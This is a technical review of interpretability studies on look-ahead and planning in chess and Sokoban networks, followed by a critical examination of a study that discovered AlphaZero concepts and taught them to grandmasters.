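Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on one part of its activations. It takes four steps:

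1. Run the network on the original position.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which the best move no longer works.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered run.
4. Let the later layers finish as usual, and measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

If the probability falls sharply, that square held information at that layer that the network needed to choose the move.

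The alteration has to ruin the tactic without being obvious. Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). They then chose the candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least. In the example, the altered square is h6, where a piece would block the rook's check from h4.

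Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The control was the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This control is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with the best of about 60.

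In the example, the most important square changes from h6 in the early layers to h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. We would expect this if the network computes how the alteration affects the rook move, then uses the result to evaluate the knight move. The opponent's reply has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

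Patching alone does not rule out a simpler explanation. The square h4 might matter because of the lines that cross it, even if the network does not represent a rook moving there.

### Heads that connect the moves

The network is a transformer, and its attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (h4 to g6 in the example).

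They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the drop from zeroing the single weight was below 1.5, so the network probably has other ways to pass on the same information.

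Jenner and colleagues identified other heads whose attention resembles the way a piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network represents a future rook move to h4, the rook heads could compute which squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. They still let information flow back to the piece's starting square, so that the move itself stayed intact. They used only puzzles whose lines continue past the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

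The effect depends on the type of piece that will land on the square, even though that piece isn't there yet, which makes the simpler explanation much less plausible.

The evidence is weaker when the first move and the reply land on different squares. Most effects shrink, and in L12H12, zeroing the single weight has less effect than zeroing all the others. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

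### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. Given the first move's target square t₁, it assigns each square y the score

(U h_y)ᵀ(V h_t₁) + c

where h_y and h_t₁ are the 768 activations on the two squares, U and V are learned matrices that reduce them to 32 numbers each, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

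The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The researchers describe the probes as predicting the move, but the layer-by-layer results are only for its target square.

Unlike a concept direction, this probe's direction changes from one position to the next. For a fixed first move, the score is linear in the activations on y, along the direction UᵀV h_t₁, which depends on the activations at t₁. A single fixed direction could therefore miss a future move that this probe would detect.

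The random network is also a fairly weak baseline, because its activations scramble the board. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stronger baseline to test an image generator that plays by drawing its move on a picture of the board. Probes on the generator's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the generator's move after that better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. The test left out squares that earlier moves had used, since a probe could otherwise succeed by finding the drawn mark. Probes predicted the future moves best at block 16 of 32. Like other probing results, these are correlational.

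### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same Leela network, using longer lines. Patching the fifth move's target square affects the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square has only a small effect, and a probe predicts that move only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz concludes that the network's look-ahead limit is near the seventh move, which is the player's fourth because the count includes both players' moves.

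The effect depends heavily on where the pieces land. When the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again, the last move matters most if the opponent's reply was a capture on the square the player first moved to, as in the knight sacrifice. It matters less if all three moves land on different squares, and least if the player captures on the square of the opponent's reply. Cruz finds this order for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's target square back to the first move's, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. There are exceptions, and another head, L12H17, carries more of this information in lines that don't end in checkmate.

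Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line. This required puzzles where the network gives two different first moves at least 30% probability each, then clearly favours one reply and one follow-up in each line. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, and vice versa. L12H12 mostly handled the two lines separately.

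This is good evidence that the network represents continuations for both candidates, but not that it compares them before the output. Suppose the first moves of A and B have probabilities of 50% and 45%, and patching lowers B's score by 1 without changing A's. B's share shrinks by a factor of e, from 45 to about 16.6, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% raises A's to 50/71.6 ≈ 70%. The network could therefore evaluate each line independently and compare them only in this last step.

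Probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had little effect. Cruz does not claim to settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

Two lines that begin from the same position share its concept score, but these results suggest that the position's activations may already represent several moves of each line. A researcher comparing the lines could perhaps look for their difference in those activations, on the squares of their future moves, instead of following the lines until they diverge.

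### Tracing a move through the whole network

Patching shows where important information is, but not what it represents. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* combines patching with learned features. The study uses BT4, a stronger Leela network that solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles and 71% of mate-in-five puzzles without search. For each layer, it trains two sparse replacements, a transcoder for the part that processes each square separately and a similar module called Lorsa for attention. Each has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

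To trace a candidate move, the method removes one feature's contribution at a time and measures how much the move's probability changes. It keeps the most influential features (200 in the main example) and links two of them when removing the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than 10%. The paper calls the resulting set of linked features a reasoning pathway.

For the knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway includes both features for the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack on h4. A feature in the last layer passes information from h4 back to g6. This is only one example, but it agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found using a different method on a different network from the same family.

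The paper's main example shows that pathways also contain facts about the position that affect whether a move is good. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Three attention features carry information about White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, and copying it to h7 lowers the checkmate's probability to 9.3%, as expected if the rook defended that pawn.

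White also has a pawn on g2 that seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate. Taking it off the board raises the probability the network assigns to the checkmate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that marks the pawn raises it to 90.6%. The paper attributes this to the network overrating its defensive needs. The interventions show that the network's choice depends on the pawn, but the paper's explanation also relies on the labels given to later features.

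The study compares the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves to find out whether different moves depend on different features. It reports the overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The last column converts this ratio to an approximate number of shared features.

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
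|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top move ahead by at most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The paper takes the low overlap as evidence of parallel reasoning about different moves. That fits Cruz's results, but some separation would occur anyway because the output scores each move from its own two squares. The lowest figure is also hard to interpret, because when the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%. The paper focuses on moves above 25% because less likely ones are more prone to noise.

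The replacements are also incomplete. They explain more than 60% of the variance in each part of the network, with the lowest share for attention in the middle layers. A pathway can therefore show only part of the computation behind a move.

### Sokoban agents plan without a search tree

The clearest example of a readable plan comes from Sokoban, a much simpler game in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push may make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. It has no search tree and no explicit model of how the game responds to its actions. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations per square, and updates these activations three times before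 every action.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The labels came from the agent's later moves, and "never" was a possible label for both. A probe that used only the 32 activations on one square did far better than one given that square's visible contents. Adding the neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan on the square it concerns. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

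A probe might predict an agent's future actions even if the agent had no plan, simply because its habits were regular. Two further tests address this:

- **Extra time.** Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. The probes' predictions became more accurate although the board hadn't changed, as if the network were improving a plan.
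- **Changing the plan.** They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route and still solve the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar length. When the vectors concerned a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

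Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan of an agent with the same design can be read without a probe. They classified 59 of the agent's 96 channels as path channels, which hold future movements of the agent or the boxes. If a "right" channel for boxes is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

To test this, they removed the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Removing it from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing it from a random 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the share by 41.3%.

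The network builds the plan with small sets of weights, called kernels, that it applies around every square:

1. Some kernels activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight paths over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels spread these back along a blocked path and erase it, so another route can take over.
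4. When two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins. Cutting the connections between them leaves both routes active.

Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

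These agents therefore plan without an explicit search tree. They represent competing plans as patterns of activation on the same board, and the network extends, erases or selects these plans as it runs. They don't store a separate future position for each sequence of moves or count visits to it. This is easier to see in Sokoban than in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent and every move affects only nearby squares.

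Single channels have a clear meaning in this network, which supports looking for sparse vectors along the original axes in networks of this type. Changing the path channels for boxes redirected the agent in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for probe vectors. For agent movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. A fitted vector can therefore predict well and still include activations that the network doesn't use for planning.

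### The reason for a line and the moves in it

A concept direction is supposed to represent why a line is good, for example because it gains space or makes the king safer. A look-ahead representation contains the moves the network expects. In the knight sacrifice, the moves are knight to g6, pawn takes g6 and rook to h4, and the line is good because Black's king is trapped and the h-file is about to open.

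A network could represent the reason for a move without representing the moves that follow. For example, it might learn that a knight sacrifice is promising when it draws away a pawn in front of a trapped king and the attacker has an active rook, and then choose the knight move without representing where the rook will go. Patching h4 should have no special effect on such a network, so Jenner and colleagues' results count against this explanation for Leela in their puzzles. The explanation remains plausible in quiet positions, where a player may want to improve the pieces without having a particular sequence in mind.

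A network could also represent the moves without representing why they work. Suppose we change the position so that Black's king can escape to g8. The rook check no longer ends the game, and White may have lost a knight for nothing. A network trained to predict beginners' moves might still represent the same three moves, because beginners often give checks that gain nothing. That representation would not have to mark the line as good. Even a strong network can represent a winning line and output a different move, as Sandmann and colleagues found in puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its output.

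Trained networks often mix representations of future moves with reasons for choosing them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a pathway for a knight sacrifice on e5 that includes both a reason, opening the d-file for a rook, and a future move, queen to f7 with check. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path channels also act somewhat like a value function, because a stronger activation both marks a route and makes the network more likely to choose it over other routes. The same activation can therefore represent both what the agent will do and how strongly it favours doing it.

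This creates a problem for directions fitted to preferred and dispreferred lines. Two moves into the knight sacrifice, White is about to play the rook to h4, and the network's late layers probably mark that square. BT4 has a last-layer feature that, when active, is on the target square of the network's top move 99.2% of the time. If AlphaZero has a similar feature, a sparse vector could separate the lines at that depth using one activation on h4, and at other depths using other squares. It would satisfy the contrast constraints by encoding the moves of the preferred line, without representing any reason for them. The risk seems greatest at layer 23, in the policy head.

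One could test for this by collecting positions where the network's top move goes to the same square for an unrelated reason, such as a rook going to h4 to defend a pawn. The vector probably represents the move if its score is as high in these positions as in those with the attack, and more likely represents the reason for the move if its score is high only in positions with a trapped king.

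## Novelty against human games and teaching a student network

Some of the fitted vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two steps. They first test whether a weaker version of AlphaZero can learn from each vector's prototypes, which rejects 97.6% of the vectors. They then test whether the remaining vectors fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, which removes 27.1% of those. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 pass the first filter and 17 or 18 pass both.

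### Choosing prototypes

The first filter requires prototypes for teaching. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues give one rule for choosing them, which is to take the 2.5% of positions with the highest concept score. The preprint's appendix gives a sample size of 30,000 positions, which would yield 750 prototypes.

A high score at one moment doesn't show that a dynamic concept is at work, so for these concepts the PNAS version keeps the positions whose lines satisfy the contrast constraints. A position qualifies whether the preferred line is ahead by 0.001 at every depth or by much more, although a larger gap presumably makes a better example. Ranking the qualifying positions by their smallest gap and keeping the top few per cent would take the size of the gap into account.

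### Finding a student that doesn't know the concept

The student must start with some knowledge of chess, because a network could not learn the whole game from one concept's prototypes. Schut and colleagues therefore use a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero's network saved during training. They estimate a checkpoint's knowledge by its overlap with the teacher, the share of test prototypes on which both networks give the highest probability to the same move. The student is the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

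Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% rejection rate to this rule, but the rule alone can't exclude many concepts. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so an untrained network would match the teacher only a few per cent of the time. Nearly every concept should therefore have some checkpoint whose agreement with the teacher is below 0.2. Schut and colleagues probably also restricted which checkpoints could serve as students, or required a minimum improvement after teaching.

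The learning curves in the PNAS version start from a student checkpoint at 16,000 training iterations. McGrath and colleagues could detect many human concepts well in AlphaZero only after about twice as many steps. If the two papers count steps the same way, the student still has a lot of ordinary chess to learn, and its progress may not depend on advanced concepts.

The early checkpoint also hints at where the prototypes came from. Schut and colleagues fitted each vector to a position where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree. If the prototypes came from the same set of positions and the teacher was the stronger version, the weaker version would have an overlap of exactly zero and would qualify as the student, even though it came long after iteration 16,000. Unless Schut and colleagues left that version out, the prototypes must come from a wider sample, perhaps the 30,000 positions in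 the appendix. In that case, only the positions behind the vectors were selected for knowledge acquired late in training, not the positions that teach the student.

### Copying the teacher

Schut and colleagues train the student on a random share of the prototypes by reducing

Σᵢ KL(π_t(xᵢ), π_s(xᵢ))

where π_t and π_s are the move probabilities of teacher and student, and the sum runs over the training prototypes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over moves of π_t log(π_t/π_s). It is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities.

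Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.59. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.19, but the student still prefers the second move, so the overlap doesn't change. If they then change to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the divergence only falls to 0.13, but the student now prefers the teacher's top move and the position counts as a success. The overlap can therefore stay the same when the student has learned a lot, or jump after a small change.

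The student is trained on only the starting position of each prototype, and it copies the teacher's network rather than the search. The search may choose a different move from the network, so a student could pass the test without learning to play the first move of the preferred line, let alone the plan behind it.

The PNAS version of the paper reports results after teaching the student network for 50 epochs, or passes through the training prototypes, while the preprint's appendix gives 5.

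### The four conditions

Any training on a stronger player's moves is likely to help a weak student. To separate this general improvement from learning the concept, Schut and colleagues train one student on the concept's prototypes and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then test both students on both kinds of position. They choose AlphaZero's games over human games because the play is better and closer to what the network trained on.

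The student taught with prototypes improves more on both tests. The numbers below are gains in percentage points, invented to match that pattern.

| Training positions | Gain on the concept's test prototypes | Gain on random test positions |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's prototypes | 20 | 12 |
| Random positions | 8 | 6 |

Here the prototypes have a 12-point advantage on the concept's own test, but they also have a 6-point advantage on random positions. Only the difference, 6 points, is specific to the concept, so comparing the two students on the concept's test alone would overstate what the concept contributed.

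The advantage on random positions is the most puzzling result. If a set of prototypes taught one narrow idea, training on random positions should prepare a student better for a test on random positions. The concepts may be broad enough to help in most positions, or the prototypes may be clearer than the average position, as they might be if the vector tracked only the expected result.

The preprint's appendix describes a different control, in which a random vector selects the prototypes, so the control positions usefully go through the same kind of selection as the real ones. It is somewhat unclear from the two versions how well the controls did. Schut and colleagues write in the PNAS version that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but they also report that students taught with random positions improve, though significantly less. A stricter control would swap the prototypes of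 two concepts that both passed. If students learned as much about concept A from B's prototypes as from A's, the prototypes would be good training data but not specific to a concept.

Schut and colleagues also compare teaching with self-play. After 50 epochs, the student does as well on the concept's test prototypes as AlphaZero would after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. Each training step in McGrath and colleagues' run used 4,096 positions, so even 10,000 steps amount to about 41 million positions. But the comparison favours teaching, because the student receives the finished network's answers and needs to improve only on one type of position, whereas a network learning by self-play has to discover good moves and improve at all of chess.

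Luck could also explain why some candidates pass the filter. When only 24 in 1,000 pass, a few may do so because their test prototypes happened to suit the student. Testing on a third group of prototypes, set aside until after the filtering, would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Comparing the span of two sets of games

The novelty filter relies on the idea that AlphaZero's games may produce activation patterns that human games don't. To look for them, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's games, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and stacked each set's activations into a matrix with one row per position. They informally treat each matrix's rank, the number of independent directions among its rows, as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

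| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues chose a sample size of 17,184 because it exceeds the number of activations in every layer, so it wouldn't limit the rank. AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than the human games at layer 19 (412 more, about 5%) and layer 23 (227 more, about 3%), so they search for new concepts in those two layers. At layer 20 both sets span the whole space, so no direction there can lie outside the span of the human games.

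AlphaZero's games are longer than human games, and a greater variety of positions could raise the rank at every layer. Schut and colleagues use the input row to check for this. The rank of AlphaZero's games is slightly lower there, so they conclude that something else causes the difference in later layers.

This control is weak because the input ranks are probably near their maximum. Across both colours, there are 736 combinations of a piece and a square it can stand on (pawns can't stand on the first or last rank). Both input ranks are close to that number, which suggests that each set contains nearly all of these combinations and that the earlier positions in the input add little to the rank. If so, the input rank can't show whether one set combines the pieces in more varied ways.

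A toy network shows how the later ranks could still differ. It has two inputs, a and b, and a layer that keeps both and adds a third activation, ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are 1. One set of games contains the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second set also contains (1, 1). The input rank is 2 for both sets. In the layer, the first set gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2. The second set adds (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The extra dimension comes from a new combination of familiar inputs, and detecting that combination requires no special knowledge.

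Rank also gives rare patterns the same weight as common ones. A single position can raise the rank by one, so as few as 412 of AlphaZero's 17,184 positions could account for the whole difference in rank at layer 19. Comparing several samples of human games with one another, matched for move number and number of games, would show how much the rank varies by chance.

The two ranks also don't determine how far the spaces overlap, because human games could span directions that AlphaZero's games lack. Calculating the overlap requires the rank of both matrices stacked together. If that rank were 8,500 at layer 19, AlphaZero's games would span 8,500 − 7,857 = 643 dimensions that human games lack, and human games would span 8,500 − 8,269 = 231 that AlphaZero's games lack.

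### The novelty score

Schut and colleagues score each concept vector by how well directions from the two sets of games can reconstruct it. They get these directions from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

Z = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are called singular vectors. They are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Σ contains the singular values, which rank the directions by how much of the matrix each accounts for.

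The printed description mixes up U and V. Z has one position per row, so each column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position, while each column of V has one entry per activation, or 16,384 at layer 19. A concept vector at that layer also has 16,384 entries, so only the columns of V can reconstruct it. Both versions of the paper use the columns of U, which they describe as a basis for the rows of Z. That description fits V, or it would fit U if Z had one position per column. The calculation as printed would add vectors of different lengths, so the error is almost certainly in the notation and not in the code.

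Write hᵢ for the i-th singular vector in activation space from human games, and aᵢ for the one from AlphaZero's games. Using the first k of each and measuring the error by squared length, the novelty score is

min over β of ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the vector better. Because the singular vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the best coefficients are simply hᵢᵀv and aᵢᵀv, and the score simplifies to

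Σᵢ (aᵢᵀv)² − Σᵢ (hᵢᵀv)²

Suppose activations are two-dimensional, and 99 of 100 human positions have activations (2, 0) while one has (0, 2). The first human direction is then (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Suppose also that the proportions are reversed in AlphaZero's games, so its first direction is (0, 1). With k = 1, three possible concept vectors score as follows.

| Concept vector | Error with human direction | Error with AlphaZero's direction | Novelty score |
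|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With k = 2, each set of directions covers the whole plane, so every error and every score is zero. The result clearly depends on k. Schut and colleagues don't set k to the rank, because that would favour the set with the larger rank. They try various values and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every one of them. (The values must stop before both errors reach zero, or no concept could pass.)

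In the first row of the table, the vector (0, 1) has the highest possible score for its length, although one human position in 100 lies exactly along it. At small k, a concept that appears only rarely in human games can therefore count as novel.

For a sparse vector, the comparison may depend on only a few activations. If v has a single non-zero entry, its score depends only on how strongly that activation features in the leading directions of each set. A vector that relies on one channel at h4 might pass because pieces go to h4 more often in AlphaZero's games than in human games.

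The filter's strictness is also hard to judge. A random vector would have a positive score about half the time at any given k, and would be positive at all values of k less often. The concepts pass 72.9% of the time, which is clearly better. But Schut and colleagues fitted them to search trees from AlphaZero's own games, so the vectors probably lean towards activations that are common in those games. Fitting vectors the same way to search trees that start from human positions would show how much of the score comes from this choice of positions.

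### Outside human games and outside human knowledge

Even a perfect novelty score would compare games rather than what the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky or hard to carry out under time pressure. The idea would then be rare in grandmaster games even if books discuss it.

The filter could also reject a concept that no human has understood, because AlphaZero's network produces the activations for the human games. These activations reflect what the network detects in a position, whether or not the players noticed it. If two grandmasters reach a position where AlphaZero would regroup its pieces across the board, and neither sees the plan, the position may still activate the plan's direction.

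The date of the human games also matters. Games from before AlphaZero would be a better baseline, because in later games players could already have adopted ideas that AlphaZero discovered, making those ideas look human. Schut and colleagues mention *Game Changer*, a book that analyses AlphaZero's ideas in detail, and say that other researchers have asked whether players are adopting them.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to define. They note that almost any complex concept is related to a known one, such as a sacrifice of material or a long-term weakness, and that a description in words will always sound familiar because the words already exist. They argue that a concept can still be new if it applies a familiar idea in an unfamiliar type of position. This is reasonable, but it makes novelty a matter of degree, and no particular score marks where an idea becomes unknown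 to people. A high score is best treated as a reason to show the concept to experts, as Schut and colleagues did with 13 concepts and four grandmasters.

### A graph of concepts

A vector that passes both filters is still unlabelled. For clues to its meaning, Schut and colleagues build a graph that connects the discovered concepts to one another and to human-labelled concepts from Stockfish's evaluation terms and the strategic puzzles.

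The preprint's appendix describes how the graph was built. Removing 580 near-duplicates from 1,371 concepts left 791. Edge weights were then estimated by regression, and edges were kept if they were significant at the 5% level. The edges are directed, so 791² = 625,681 are possible, counting an edge from each concept to itself. The graph contains 180,609 of them, or 29%.

The many near-duplicate vectors are mildly encouraging, because nearly identical vectors from different games probably reflect something that recurs. But duplicates could also come from neighbouring positions in one game, or from fitting the same search tree in two ways.

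Schut and colleagues illustrate the graph with a concept they describe as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, often to improve the placement of the player's own pieces. The concept has a positive edge to White's space, which they interpret to mean that the plan gains space. The edge from space back to the concept is negative, and they suggest this is because space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. The edges between the concept and recapturing are positive in both directions, perhaps because the plan wins back material later.

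These readings are plausible, but the pattern for space could arise without any plan. A player with unusually little space tends to have more a few moves later, because unusual values rarely last. Any concept that scores highly in cramped positions could therefore have a negative edge from space and a positive edge to it, unless the regression controls for the earlier amount of space.

Individual edges are hard to interpret because there are so many. Each concept has an average of 228 outgoing edges, so a reader can nearly always find some that support a given interpretation. A 5% significance level would produce about 31,000 edges even if no two concepts were related. Most of the 180,609 edges are therefore probably not due to chance, but two concepts can be related merely because both are common in endgames. The weights don't reliably show how strongly two concepts are related, because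 they also depend on how often the concepts occur together. A close relation between two rare concepts may get a lower weight than a loose one between two common concepts.

Schut and colleagues verified the graph on two concepts, using five related and five unrelated concepts for each. A test of this size could detect a graph that was mostly noise, but it can't establish how many edges are meaningful. One could test all the edges for stability by fitting the graph separately to two halves of the games and counting the edges that appear in both with the same sign.

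## Teaching the concepts to grandmasters and putting them into words

Four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's answers, and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues take this as a first demonstration that top players can learn unnamed concepts from AlphaZero. The improvement is probably real, but the players may only have got better at guessing which moves AlphaZero would choose.

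### Three phases and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues recruited players ranked in the top 0.004% worldwide. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's Lichess post about the preprint, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' earlier paper on AlphaZero, so at least one of the four already knew its style of play.

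Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept that had passed both the teaching filter and the novelty filter. Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four. No two players shared a concept, because Schut and colleagues wanted to try as many concepts as possible. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again, this time with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred.
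3. The player solved new puzzles from the same concepts, again about four for each.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. The players were never told which puzzles belonged to the same concept. In each phase, they also briefly explained their thinking in writing. Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count puzzles repeated in the second phase again, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions.

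| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The counts come from the PNAS version. The preprint gives only percentages, and its final score for the fourth grandmaster is 44%, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The PNAS table lists 15 puzzles for that score but still shows a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16.

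### How much so few puzzles can show

With 12 puzzles, each is worth about 8 percentage points, so one lucky answer changes a score noticeably. Only the first grandmaster's gain would be hard to explain by luck. If their ability had stayed the same, the chance that all five correct answers would fall in the second batch would be about 1 in 54. The fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before.

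Pooling the players gives a gain of 22 points. If we treat every puzzle as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 40 points. This suggests that the players improved, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because puzzles from the same concept and the same player are not independent.

The PNAS version adds an analysis by concept. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant.

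That standard error can't be right if it is the usual one for 13 changes. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, with eight gains and two losses. The standard error is smallest with five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1, and even then it is 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, while the reported figure implies seven. A t-test would give a p-value of at least about 0.02, and a simpler test that only counts gains and losses gives 0.11. Schut and colleagues withhold the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't recalculate the figure.

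The results also provide almost no evidence about which individual concepts people can learn. Suppose the teaching worked equally well for every concept and raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before and four after, a player would still fail to improve on about a third of the concepts by chance, or four or five of the 13. The actual number was five. If nobody had learned anything, chance alone would have produced a gain on four or five concepts. The observed number was eight, which is some evidence of learning overall.

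Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They describe the work as a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept.

### Other reasons for a better score

The study has no control group, and the grandmasters worked on different puzzles before and after the teaching. The puzzles were split at random, so the second batch was not easier by design, but with four puzzles per concept it could well have been easier by chance. Giving two players the same concept with the batches in opposite orders would have balanced out any difference in difficulty.

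A harder problem is that the second phase gives players the answers to 12 or 16 puzzles. A player who reads them learns that the natural move is often wrong and that the right one may be a quiet regrouping or a strange sacrifice. This alone could raise the player's next score, even if the player learned nothing about the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that elite players are less open to it than weaker players because they search for non-obvious ideas all the time.

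This reply is only partly convincing. Elite players do look for unusual ideas, but they also have to decide which to trust, and the answer key gives them evidence for that decision. The first grandmaster went from no correct answers to five, perhaps because he or she had been finding AlphaZero's moves and rejecting them. The missing labels also matter, because a player who doesn't know which four positions belong together will find it hard to learn what they have in common, but can still pick up the general style.

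An easy control would have been to add some puzzles to the last phase from concepts another player had studied. If players improved as much on these as on their own concepts, the gain would be general. There is some reason to expect a general gain, since the student network also improved on random positions after training on a concept's prototypes.

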